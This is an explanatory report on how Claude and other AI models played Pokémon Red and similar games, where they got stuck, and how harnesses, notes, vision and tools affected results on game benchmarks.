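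He added two tools for Opus 4.7. One lets Claude enlarge a region of the screen, which often helps language models make out details even though it adds no information to the picture. The other lets Claude save all or part of a screenshot and look at it again later. Opus 4.7 could also queue longer sequences of button presses in one step and press "A" several times in a row in menus and conversations, so running away from a battle took fewer steps and used less of the context window.

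Some of these changes made the game easier and others made it harder, and nobody measured their separate effects. The tools for reading the screen, in particular, could explain an improvement that viewers credited to the model's vision.

### Where Opus 4.5 lost its time

Opus 4.5 took roughly 1,000 steps to cross Mt. Moon, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had spent about three days. Opus 4.5's first long delay came at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, where a small tree blocks the way and the player has to remove it with a move called Cut. Opus 4.5 walked round the building for about 8,000 steps, or four days, looking for an open path. It associated Cut with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. It also tried to walk through walls.

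Eventually it left and went to the Team Rocket Hideout, a basement full of arrow tiles. There it spent about 9,000 steps on one problem because it kept missing two arrows that pointed away from its goal. When it came back to the gym, more than 13,000 steps after leaving, it found the tree almost at once.

Silph Co., an office tower with many floors, took just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for everything before it. The player needs the Card Key to get through the tower's locked doors. The key lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way part of the building and, like other items, looks like a small ball. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and usually failed to notice them, although the harness marked them with a small text label. It rarely noticed the Card Key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. It searched the same floors repeatedly for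 weeks, then picked up the key on one trip for no reason that viewers could identify.

Viewers had expected even more trouble in the Safari Zone, the pay-per-visit area where Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed 17 visits on its first run. Opus 4.5 finished there in about 8,000 steps. It searched systematically, wrote down where it had been and found Surf. It had earlier mentioned Strength, the move that pushes boulders, but it ignored the gold teeth nearby, which the player has to trade for that move. Much later it had to return for them, and it used its notes to get back quickly.

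The worst delay was in the Cinnabar Mansion, a ruined house where switches open some barriers and close others. Opus 4.5 needed about 112,000 steps to find the key inside. It could not work out how the switches affected the barriers, and it kept writing mistakes into its notes. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares the eventual success to monkeys at last typing Shakespeare. The puzzle is particularly hard for a player who depends on written notes. A note about a dead end in the Safari Zone stays true, but a note that a passage in the mansion is closed may become false at the next press of a switch, so a useful note must also record how the switches were set.

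| Model | Part of the game | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Mt. Moon | about 1,000 | Crossed |
| Opus 4.5 | Erika's gym, first attempt | about 8,000 | Left without finding the way in |
| Opus 4.5 | Silph Co. | just over 50,000 | Finished |
| Opus 4.5 | Safari Zone | about 8,000 | Found Surf, missed the gold teeth |
| Opus 4.5 | Cinnabar Mansion | about 112,000 | Finished |
| Opus 4.5 | Victory Road | – | Unfinished when the run ended |
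| Opus 4.6 | Start of the game to Victory Road | about 30,000 | Reached |
| Opus 4.6 | Victory Road | – | Unfinished after months |
| Opus 4.7 | Whole game | no reliable count | Finished in May 2026 |

### Opus 4.6 catches up and stops

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 needed at least 199,000, counting the 29,000 before Silph Co. and those it spent in the tower, the Safari Zone and the mansion. This more than sixfold difference is a misleading measure of efficiency because most of it comes from the tower and the mansion. Without them, the count for Opus 4.5 falls to about 37,000 plus the travel in between, not far above the total for Opus 4.6. The two buildings also account for most of the difference in days. According to viewers' records, Opus 4.5 took 59 days to get as far as Opus 4.6 got in nine, and 45 of the 50 extra days were spent in those buildings.

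The two models were fairly close on the easy stretches. The large gain came at the two places where Opus 4.5 had repeated the same wrong ideas with small variations, so Opus 4.6 did not play six times as well throughout the game. Giving up a wrong idea after a day instead of a month saves a great deal of time where a model gets stuck, but very little elsewhere.

In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches to open the way ahead. Boulders can't be pulled, so a careless push can leave one stuck against a wall. Opus 4.6 solved the first of these puzzles by pushing the boulder to every tile it could reach. Later puzzles had too many tiles for this method, and Opus 4.6 began to write that there might be no switch. It was still in Victory Road when Opus 4.7 replaced it.

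### Sight, and the dispute over the switches

Poor vision is the most obvious explanation for many of these delays. The models of early 2025 could hardly tell a door from a tree. Opus 4.5 found doors easily and recognised important buildings as soon as they came into view, but it still had difficulty with small objects. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that neither Opus 4.5 nor Opus 4.6 could see the switches in Victory Road, so both had to push the boulders blind. According to the essay, better vision was the improvement that let Opus 4.7 finish the game. It saw the switches without using the zoom tool, which Hershey had probably added for this problem.

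A viewer who commented on the essay disagrees, reporting that Opus 4.6, and perhaps Opus 4.5, did see the switch, in the sense that it described a tile that looked different from the others. It often mistook the tile for an item and ignored it, as it usually ignored items. When it found that the tile was not an item, it called it floor decoration. A few times it wrote that the tile could be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose. It also sometimes considered finding the right tile before moving any boulder, but then a ladder or another open path distracted it. Children who played the game in the 1990s did not know what the switches looked like either, but a player who needs somewhere to put a boulder and sees one odd tile should try that tile first.

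The Card Key gives this argument some support. In Silph Co. the harness labelled items in text, so Opus 4.5 did not rely on vision alone to detect them. It still ignored the key for weeks, which suggests that better information about the screen does not help much if the model disregards it.

However, Opus 4.7, which saw the switches clearly, did get through. The commenter's evidence also comes from Claude's written reasoning, which can be a poor guide to what a model got from a picture. When Claude wrote that a blurred circle might be a switch, it may have been guessing, with little influence from the picture. Poor sight can itself lead to bad reasoning, since "decoration" is a more reasonable guess for a model that can't tell the circle from an item or a floor pattern than for someone who sees a raised button.

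The two accounts may explain different parts of the failure. Weak vision can explain why Opus 4.6 didn't recognise the switch, but not why it didn't test the one tile that stood out, which would have taken little time compared with the months it spent there. Someone could have tested whether vision was the main obstacle by labelling each switch in text and seeing whether Opus 4.6 then solved the puzzles easily or kept pushing boulders at random. There is no record of anyone trying this.

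Opus 4.7's play suggests that sight was not enough. In one puzzle, its notes and stored screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to decide to push the boulder left until it reached the switch. It also mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it could not work out where to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else and solved the problem when it came back. It could see the trees that the player can cut but did not always recognise them as such, and it could tell which way the arrow tiles in the Team Rocket Hideout pointed only after zooming in.

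Knowledge of other games from the training data also affected how the models interpreted the screen. The streamed version adds colour to the original game and gives Cerulean City blue roofs. In later *Pokémon* games, a blue roof marks a shop and a red one marks a Pokémon Center, so every model at first took the city's Pokémon Center for a shop, even though the building has "Poké" written on it. Opus 4.7 corrected the mistake with the help of a stored screenshot.

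### Overlooking what is in view

Some of Opus 4.5's failures involved objects that it could see well at other times. It walked past the tree while looking for an open path to Erika's gym, then noticed it minutes later on its way back, when it had stopped looking for a path. In the Team Rocket Hideout, it stood dozens of times at a spot where the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to its left, but it mentioned the tiles on fewer than five of those visits. Its goal was to the right, and it looked for a route in that direction.

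People do something similar. In a well-known psychology experiment, many viewers counting basketball passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. People usually notice the gorilla on a second viewing, but Opus 4.5 repeatedly overlooked the same arrows.

Opus 4.5 made the opposite error just as often, reporting things that were not there when it was close to a goal. During its long search for a lift in the hideout, it mistook a grey wall for the lift, although it had earlier seen the real one. It also tried to step onto green boxes as if they were arrow tiles, though at other times it easily told the two apart. Its errors therefore depended on what it was looking for as well as on picture quality, and a simple test of whether the model can name objects in a screenshot would probably have missed them.

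*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that this fault was much weaker in Opus 4.7, but not gone. In the hideout, the new model followed its notes, tried everything it hadn't yet tried and found the part of the maze that Opus 4.5 had kept overlooking. The essay leaves open whether this is a separate improvement or a result of better vision. A model that misreads fewer objects will also misread fewer of them near its goal.

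### Notes in place of memory

Viewers have compared Claude to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories and relies on a notebook. Opus 4.5 could usually stay consistent with about the last 15 minutes of play, which were still in its context window. Its only record of earlier play was its own summaries and notes. Playing the game does not change the model's parameters, however long the run lasts.

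People with this kind of amnesia also keep much of what they learned before the illness, just as Claude keeps what it learned in training. Claude knows who the gym leaders are and roughly where the story goes, but not which room it visited yesterday. People with this amnesia can still get better at some skills with practice, even if they don't remember practising, but Claude improves only if it writes down something useful and reads it at the right time.

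Pictures are especially hard to keep in writing, because a description of a few coloured dots is a poor substitute for the image. By the time children reach Victory Road, they have picked up dozens of items and know what an item looks like. Opus 4.6 had seen as many but kept no images, so it could mistake a switch for an item as easily at the end of the game as at the beginning. The stored screenshots partly solved this problem for Opus 4.7.

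When its notes were right, Opus 4.5 could usually repeat something it had done once and written down. Opus 4.6 took even better notes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* contrasts them with an earlier model's notes, which recorded facts such as that Weedle, a caterpillar Pokémon, is poisonous. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had three badges and ten files in orderly folders, including a file of lessons from its own failures. One lesson was to try every starting point in a maze of arrow tiles, because they lead to different places. Another was how to beat a particular Pokémon before it could put its opponent to sleep.

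The advice about mazes is general enough to help in a maze the model has never seen, and Opus 4.5 had needed this sort of advice in the hideout. The model drew the lesson from experience and could apply it later with no change to its parameters. But Anthropic chose the examples, and they do not show how often such a lesson changed what Claude did. Some entries, such as the 20-item limit on the player's bag, also appear in guides to the game, so the model may have known them already.

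The same file records that a certain wall is solid along its whole length. An entry like this saves hours if it is true, but if it is false, the model will avoid the one opening it needs, and it has no memory of the original test that might make it doubt the result. *On Getting Unstuck* finds the same pattern across Claude's troubles, in which Claude wrote a guess in its notes and from then on acted on it as a fact. The essay's author, Joe Rogero, got this diagnosis by asking Opus 4.7, which had no memory of the runs and must have relied on what others had written. The episodes, from the blackout strategy of 2025 to the mansion, do support the diagnosis.

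Claude can also delete useful notes. Opus 4.6 wrote down what a switch in Victory Road looked like, and the note helped it with the next puzzles. Later, while tidying its files, it kept other notes but deleted this description, which may have been the most valuable sentence of the run. A person who had found that switch after weeks of searching would be unlikely to forget what it looked like. People remember surprising and important events without deciding to, whereas Claude had to judge in advance which facts would matter.

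### Little exploration and narrow goals

People who are lost in a game tend to walk as far as they can in every direction and try everything they find. Opus 4.5 often moved one square, reasoned at length, and moved back. It could spend days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever going more than 20 tiles that way. It would leave the corner of a room unexplored because it had already concluded the goal was elsewhere.

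One viewer suggested that boredom might be useful because it drives people away from whatever isn't working. Claude had no equivalent. Viewers declared the Opus 4.5 run hopeless several times, and each time the model kept going until it happened on the answer. A person with the same difficulties would have given up long before Victory Road. Claude's persistence got it further into the game but also hid how poor its search was, since even an inefficient search eventually succeeds if nothing limits the number of steps.

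Later models got out of loops sooner, as far as viewers could tell. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* rates Opus 4.7 as better than Opus 4.5 at noticing that something isn't working, though a little more stubborn than Opus 4.6. A commenter found Opus 4.7, if anything, too ready to change course. It often left a cave or building as soon as it had trouble and came back after doing something elsewhere, even when it could have solved the puzzle by staying. In Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up the dark cave. This is the usual advice for the game because human players need Flash to see the way, but Claude did not need it, since the harness was already marking every tile it could walk on.

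Both observers may be right, since a model can leave a building quickly but be slow to drop an idea while inside it. Leaving Erika's gym helped Opus 4.5, because it noticed the tree when it returned, while leaving Rock Tunnel only delayed Opus 4.7. The two situations look much alike during a run, which makes it difficult to change tasks at the right time.

Models also explored little in a quite different game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 across 30 playthroughs of a card game in its *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. The models tried comparatively few kinds of deck, although four fifths of the runs were for learning and a sensible player would have used them to try many. All three models are newer than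 Opus 4.5, and the game doesn't depend on reading blurred pictures, so trouble reading images cannot be the whole reason models explore so little.

Opus 4.5 also worked on one small goal at a time and mostly ignored things that would be useful later. The gold teeth are the clearest case, since picking them up would have taken a few steps and leaving them meant a second trip. Opus 4.7 did better in the final battles. After losing a close match to the Champion, it bought healing items and items that revive a fainted Pokémon, and it used one in the deciding battle. It needed only a few attempts, and some regular viewers were surprised at how quickly it finished.

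Opus 4.7 had also worked out how trainers behave. These opponents stand on the map and start a battle when the player walks into their line of sight. Opus 4.5 treated such battles as chance events, while Opus 4.7 could see a trainer on the screen and walk around them. The rule is simple and widely known, so Opus 4.5 had very likely read it many times, yet this knowledge had no effect on its play. To use the rule, a model must connect it with the direction the trainer is facing and with its own planned route.

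### How much the win shows

Opus 4.7's memory, vision and ability to change tactics were each somewhat better than before, and together these improvements were just enough. Neither the essay nor *On Getting Unstuck* treats the model as a sudden leap. In a game with a fixed sequence of obstacles, such gradual progress produces an abrupt result. Opus 4.6 was already good enough for nearly all of *Pokémon Red*, but it could have stayed in Victory Road indefinitely, because a player who can't solve the boulder puzzles can't advance, however good it is at everything else.

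Luck also helped. When earlier Claude models were confused, they used the move Dig to leave a cave, which reset the puzzles and destroyed hours of progress. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, none of the Pokémon it was carrying could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. One viewer thinks this mattered a good deal. Another thinks Dig would only have slowed Opus 4.7 down, because its notes on the boulder puzzles were so good that it re-solved several of them without needing to.

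Some viewers wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on the game, given the publicity the stream had attracted. Others replied that the company would have done so sooner if it wanted an easy win, and that the gains were small and spread across many skills. This argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check it. Later models could also have become more familiar with the game without deliberate training. Accounts of the stream, with detailed descriptions of the places where Claude got stuck, had been on the web since early 2025 and may have been in later models' training data.

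The models knew a lot about the game. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that later versions of Claude referred to the order of the story, the rough position of exits and even the floor of Silph Co. on which the player finds the key. They seemed to know almost nothing about how to solve the individual puzzles. The long delays mostly came where this general knowledge was not enough, because the player also had to recognise an object or keep track of changing barriers. Human players can also get stuck with a walkthrough. Rogero recalls repeatedly failing a puzzle in *Final Fantasy X* as a child with the printed solution in his hands.

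*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August review of forecasts made in January, is more generous. One forecast gave an 80 per cent chance that by the end of the year an AI system would play *Pokémon*, or a game of similar difficulty, as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness gave. The review counts this as already achieved, citing Opus 4.7's win and a faster run through a related game by a newer model, Fable 5. Most of the support for that judgement has to come from Fable 5's run, because Opus 4.7 finished its game but needed a day to push a boulder left, which a typical ten-year-old would not.

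The review also compares how much computation a child and a model use. It assumes that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ for each token. On these figures, one second of a child's thinking takes as much computation as 2,500 tokens, so the model may be the more efficient learner even when it takes longer. But the brain figure is very uncertain, and the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the model, including on guides to the game.

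Step counts are a poor way to compare Opus 4.7 with its predecessors. *Hurtling through 2026* puts the winning run at about 112,000 steps but gives the same number for Opus 4.5's time in the Cinnabar Mansion, so the figure may be a mix-up. Even a correct count would be hard to interpret, because Opus 4.7 could press more buttons in each step. One commenter suspects that it needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress. Pressing more buttons per step might have helped Opus 4.6, or might only have let it make mistakes faster. Several viewers asked how the older models would do with the new harness, but nobody could tell them because a full game takes so long and costs so much.

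## March to July 2026: measuring the model apart from its harness

A better harness can raise one model's score much more than another's, so the ranking of models can depend on which harness they all use.

The scores in this table are invented. Model A reads pictures well and plans badly, while model B does the opposite. Each plays the same game with two harnesses, one of which adds an exact text map of the screen.

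| Invented scores (% of game finished) | Screenshot only | Screenshot and text map |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 20 | 70 |

Model A leads by 20 points with the screenshot, and model B leads by 20 with the map. Their averages are equal, so which model is better depends on the harness. Testing A with the screenshot and B with the map gives B a 30-point lead. The map adds 10 points to A's score and 50 to B's, so how much of that lead it explains depends on which model is used to measure its effect. The 2025 comparison between the Claude and Gemini streams likewise involved two models in two different harnesses. Testing all four combinations takes more runs than are practical with a whole *Pokémon* game, so researchers turned to shorter tasks.

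### Switching parts of the harness on and off

BALROG, a 2024 collection of six text and grid games, gave models a text description with or without a picture, and kept earlier observations in the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* that BALROG tested models without long reasoning. Their own tests included reasoning models, and they built a harness with parts they could switch on and off.

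The perception module turns the screen into text, such as a list of the coordinates of every box and wall. The memory module stores recent positions and moves and prompts the model to review its last action. The reasoning module combines information from both and picks the next move. The team used four puzzle games: *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban*, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

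Ten models played both with and without the harness. In the three games where random play earns varying scores, the models beat the random average in 17 of 30 model-game pairings without the harness and in 29 with it. Some did much worse than random without it. In *2048*, random moves averaged 100.4 points, while GPT-4o averaged 70.4 without the harness and 106.7 with it. According to Zhang and colleagues, models that do not reason at length tend to repeat moves the game has already rejected, and the memory module helps them stop. Memory alone tended to help in *2048* and *Candy Crush*, while perception alone helped more in *Sokoban* and *Tetris*, where the layout of the board matters more.

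Two models changed places in *Tetris* when the harness was added, as in the invented example. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 19.0 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 12.3. With it, Flash averaged 16.3 and Pro 23.3. Each average comes from only three runs, and among so many pairs of models, some would probably change places by chance.

*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 12 commercial games, including *Pokémon Red* up to the first gym leader. It also compared four ways of prompting: asking for an action directly, or asking the model first to reflect on its last action, to plan, or to do both. For GPT-4o, the best choice depended on the game. In the farming game *Stardew Valley*, it scored 34.5 with neither reflection nor planning, 15.6 with reflection, 54.9 with planning and 81.4 with both. In the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, it scored 85.3 with reflection alone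 and 52.8 with both. The value of reflection or planning therefore depends on whether the other is also used, as well as on the model and the game. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, gained little from either, perhaps because the longer prompts confused it.

These results complicate Orak's own ranking. For each game, Park and colleagues chose the prompting method that had worked best for GPT-4o, then used it for every model. GPT-4o tied with the newer GPT-5 on average rank, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. A method chosen to suit GPT-5 might have separated them. Using the same harness for every model removes one source of unfairness, but that harness may still favour one model over the others.

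Pictures helped less than one might expect. GPT-4o scored 81.4 in *Stardew Valley* from a text description alone, 41.9 from the text and picture together, and zero from the picture alone. A text description was not always enough for a high score, however. In *Super Mario*, no model averaged above 38 when given the positions of obstacles in text, or above 41 when given the picture as well, while three human novices all scored 100.

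Park and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on records of good play from ten of the games and tested them on the other two. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 0.1 to 3.1 in *2048* and from 31.8 to 34.4 in *Super Mario*. Its *2048* score is still far below the novices' 22.7, and its gain in *Super Mario* is smaller than the variation between runs. When they trained Llama on all 12 games, its score on a simulated shopping site rose from zero to between 8 and 13 per cent, but a smaller model got worse at the same task. Much of the improvement in the games came from giving valid commands more reliably, which helps in a new game but is a modest kind of generalisation.

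### Battles against other programs

The largest attempt at a common standard came from a competition that ran from July to December 2025 and drew more than 100 teams. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes the results and the permanent benchmark that followed. One track has two-player battles, and the other is a race through the opening of the 2004 game *Pokémon Emerald*.

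Each player brings a team of six Pokémon to a battle. Every turn, both players choose from about nine options at the same time, without knowing everything about the other team. Chance affects the outcome, and a battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns. The organisers estimate that the newest set of rules allows up to about 10⁵⁶⁴ positions, compared with 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. Players reach far fewer in practice, because most possible teams are bad.

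The main rating comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength *s* and estimates the chance that agent *i* beats agent *j* as

*s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

Agents that had trained on battles, or that used ordinary search programs, took all the top places. Under the oldest rules, PA-Agent, a neural network trained on human games and then on games between programs, won the final 50–28. Under the newest rules, Foul Play, which contains no language model, won 50–14. It guesses the hidden parts of the opposing team from what it has seen, then searches ten or more turns ahead along promising lines. The organisers' own best network, Kakuna, has an estimated 82 per cent chance of beating a random human opponent on a public server under the oldest rules and 71 per cent under the newest. The organisers consider their strongest agents competitive with top human players, but not better.

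The competition understated what language models could do, because they had only 60 to 90 seconds per turn. Models that ran short of time switched to a simpler method or forfeited, so the organisers later added a version with almost unlimited time. Its harness writes out the battle as text and searches a few moves ahead, assuming the opponent will reply well, and the language model judges the resulting positions. The search raised the chance that Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, would beat a randomly chosen opponent from 29 to 53 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash reached 71 per cent without the search, but its opponents were other language models, so that figure does not show that it plays as well as Kakuna.

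Karten and colleagues regard battling as an out-of-distribution test, although the models have read a great deal about *Pokémon*. They argue that if this reading were enough, small models would know the relevant facts too, and the gap between large and small models would be narrower. The argument is weak, because larger models usually remember more facts as well as reasoning better. Some failures do look like trouble using knowledge. Qwen models sometimes spent their whole turn rechecking the basic fact that water beats fire.

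Battling ability also seemed almost unrelated to standard benchmark scores ("nearly orthogonal", in Karten and colleagues' words). An earlier analysis of 83 models on 49 benchmarks had found that two factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation, which means, roughly, that a few results are enough to predict the rest. Karten and colleagues added battle scores for the 16 models that appeared in both studies, and the same two factors explained only 27 per cent of the variation in battling.

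This goes too far. They also compared how the models ranked on each benchmark with how they ranked in battles, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation's average size was 0.45, and the highest was 0.77. With 16 models, chance alone would produce an average size of about 0.2. The results are consistent with a moderate relation, though 16 models are too few to measure it well. The battle scores also depend partly on the search harness, which may help some models more than others.

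### A race to the first gym

The other track is a race from the start of *Pokémon Emerald* to a win over the first gym leader, Roxanne, with 15 milestones along the way. The agent receives the screen and some information about its Pokémon, such as their levels and health, but not the state of puzzles or the location of items. The game keeps running while the agent reasons, so slow reasoning adds to its time. The streams of 2025 had paused the game, so a model could take any amount of time over each step.

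Six of the 22 teams with valid entries finished. The table lists some of their times, along with times for people and for models in the organisers' own harness.

| Player | Method | Time (hours:minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human speedrunner | – | 0:18 |
| Heatz | Network trained on a language model's scripts | 0:40 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Reinforcement learning | 1:15 |
| Average human player | – | 1:22 |
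| Anthonys | Language model with harness | 1:29 |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with harness | 2:04 |
| Organisers' entry | Gemini 3 Flash with harness | about 2:24 (mean) |
| Organisers' entry | Claude Sonnet 4.5 with harness | 6:25 to 20:45 |

Karten and colleagues conclude that specialised methods beat general language models. The specialised methods did produce faster race times, but the two fastest agents had already trained on this stretch of the game. Race times do not measure how much experience an agent needed, and Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on that. The Hamburg team trained several small networks for different parts of the route and found that little beyond basic navigation carried over from one to another. Their agent was fast on the route it knew, but there is no reason to expect it to play another game well.

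The language-model entries had a different kind of help. Deepest's harness drew its map only from tiles the agent had seen, as a player would. But it contained a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as which first Pokémon to choose against Roxanne, and reference pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. Deepest finished in 649 steps, the fewest of any team (Heatz took 1,608), but came fifth by time.

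To compare models, the organisers ran five of them in the same harness. It includes a route-finding program, a store of discoveries and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and getting unstuck. Another helper checks whether the agent has finished a goal before it moves on. The helper for getting unstuck can consult map data from the game, whereas the critic in Claude's 2025 harness had only Claude's notes. In early tests, agents could also consult a *Pokémon* wiki, which the final harness leaves out. The wiki sometimes made play worse because agents found contradictory advice or applied advice for a different game.

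Even with the harness fixed, the models' ranking depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash finished sooner than Gemini 3 Pro but used more actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its slowest run took more than three times as long as its fastest, so a single run would be a poor guide to its speed.

Without a harness, leading models made almost no progress. They wandered, got stuck in conversations and repeated actions that had failed. Karten and colleagues attribute this to the game being out of distribution, but even a familiar long game would be hard for a model with no lasting record of its progress. The researchers also tried Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, harnesses that AI companies built for programming. These had tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding routes, but relied on the context window for memory. The agents often misjudged their progress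 and got lost. The same models did better in the organisers' harness, so much of the failure came from how the coding harnesses handled memory and plans.

Vending-Bench, a 2025 test from the company Andon Labs, found a similar loss of coherence in a setting with no maze or blurred picture. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task is simple, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most of its runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong, for instance after it misread a delivery schedule. The models rarely recovered. The breakdowns were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

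### When a model rewrites the harness

People designed nearly all of these harnesses by watching models fail and adding whatever was missing. In 2026 several groups tried to automate that work. In harness evolution, a language model reads the records of earlier attempts, changes the prompt, tools or memory, runs the agent again and repeats. Early reports were encouraging, but in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the studies had not checked whether simply making more attempts would do as well, and that they had tuned the harness on the same tasks they used for the final score.

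The first problem matters because, as with pass-at-*k*, more attempts give the agent more chances to succeed even if it has not improved. A method that makes five attempts, changes the harness between them and keeps the best result will look successful even if the changes do nothing.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands to a computer. Two of the methods leave the harness unchanged. In parallel sampling the agent makes five separate attempts, and in sequential refinement it learns from each attempt before making the next. The other two methods rewrite the harness, either once per round for all the tasks or separately for each task. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

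| Method | No tests available: final answer correct (%) | Tests available: solved in at least one of five attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| One harness rewritten for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

In both columns, the best simple method did at least as well as rewriting the harness. To address the second problem, the researchers let the models improve a shared harness on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 per cent both before and after.

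The edits were sensible, but many recorded the solution to a particular task. One specified which version of a program to install, and another listed facts about a certain dataset. Such notes help when the same task appears again, much as contamination does, but are useless on other tasks. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little for a harness to improve, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve.

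### Tools for an unfamiliar game

They then tried two sets of games that left more room for improvement and gave detailed feedback. One was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, small puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Finishing levels in fewer moves earns a higher score. In these games, the agent could change its harness at any point during play.

With a fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3. It reached 59.3 when it could keep and revise notes, and 77.5 when it could also write its own tools. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the three scores were 21.1, 25.9 and 38.2. Notes and tools together raised each model's score by about 80 per cent.

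In one game, the player has to match symbols. When GPT-5.6 Terra could only keep notes, it misjudged the size of the symbols and could not compare them reliably. It tried one combination after another and spent 1,320 moves on the second level without solving it. Its notes filled up with lists of rejected combinations but did not correct the misreading. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that corrected the misreading by reading the symbols pixel by pixel and checking whether they matched after a rotation or reflection. It then solved the level in 32 moves and the whole game in 256.

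In another game, the player moves tiles around rings. Opus 4.8 finished it under both conditions, but with notes alone it needed 133 moves for the last level. With tools, it wrote a program to search for a short sequence of moves and needed 20. It wrote about 11 tools per game on average and used them 132 times.

The other set consists of five established games from the EdgeBench benchmark, including the dungeon game *NetHack* and a transport simulation. The agent writes a program that plays the game and has 12 hours to improve it. Changing the harness raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4, though scores fell in three of the ten pairings of model and game.

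Wang and colleagues describe both sets as out of distribution, but the ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to wholly new tasks than *NetHack* does. *NetHack* dates from 1987 and has decades of guides, so each randomly generated dungeon is a new instance of a well-known game. EdgeBench's time budget also includes the hours an agent spends changing its harness, while the ARC-AGI-3 limit of 2,000 applies only to moves in the game. Agents with tools could therefore do far more computation between moves without using up the limit, which may explain part of the larger gain.

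The researchers also did not test whether a harness from one game helps in another. The models adapted to each game separately, and the failed transfer on Terminal-Bench is a reason to doubt that their tools would be useful elsewhere without changes. The ability to write such tools did carry over from game to game.

### Who gets the credit

A text map that a person adds to a harness makes the game easier, so some of the credit for the result belongs to that person. But if the model writes a map-reading program itself, from what it has seen during the test, the program is part of the model's own performance. A fairer test might therefore start with a very simple harness and let the model build the rest, as long as everything it builds counts towards its budget and is deleted before the next game.

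This would not separate the model from the harness completely, because someone still has to decide what the model may build. Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 or 77.5 depending on whether it was allowed to write tools. The starting harness also matters. Opus 4.8 scored about the same in plain Claude Code (44.3) as in the researchers' fixed harness (43.3), but GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 4.6 in plain Codex CLI, compared with 21.1 in the fixed harness.

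Heatz's entry in the *Pokémon* race shows how far the tools a language model writes can replace it. The model did its main work before the race began, dividing the route into smaller goals and writing a program to reach each one. It revised the programs that failed, and some of them included their own route search. The team then trained a neural network to imitate the programs and improved it through practice, after which the network found shorter routes and avoided unnecessary battles.

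Self-written tools are also relevant to the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, where the models might have memorised the programs they wrote. The search program for the tile game uses a textbook method too, but to apply it Opus 4.8 had to work out from the screen what each control did and which tiles belonged where, and no textbook contains those rules. The program then carried out the long search without the errors that models make when they work through many steps themselves.

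## June 2026 onwards: known games finished with little help and with much

In June 2026, a month after Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, Anthropic announced that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of the same game, using only screenshots. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game *Portal*, and Jev, a model that writes no text and cannot see the screen, finished *Pokémon Red* with a great deal of help. Players have been writing guides to all these games for many years, so a model may have little left to discover even when its harness gives it no help.

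### What Anthropic published

Anthropic showed a time-lapse of the run on the launch page for Fable 5. According to the caption, Claude played from start to finish using raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game state. In the announcement, Anthropic called the harness "minimal, vision-only" and said that earlier Claude models had struggled with *FireRed* even with helpful tools.

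These supports made up for earlier models' trouble reading the screen. Guides can't replace them, because no guide can show which tile the character is on at a given moment. If Anthropic's description is right, Fable 5 reads the screen much better than the 2025 models did, whatever it remembers about the game.

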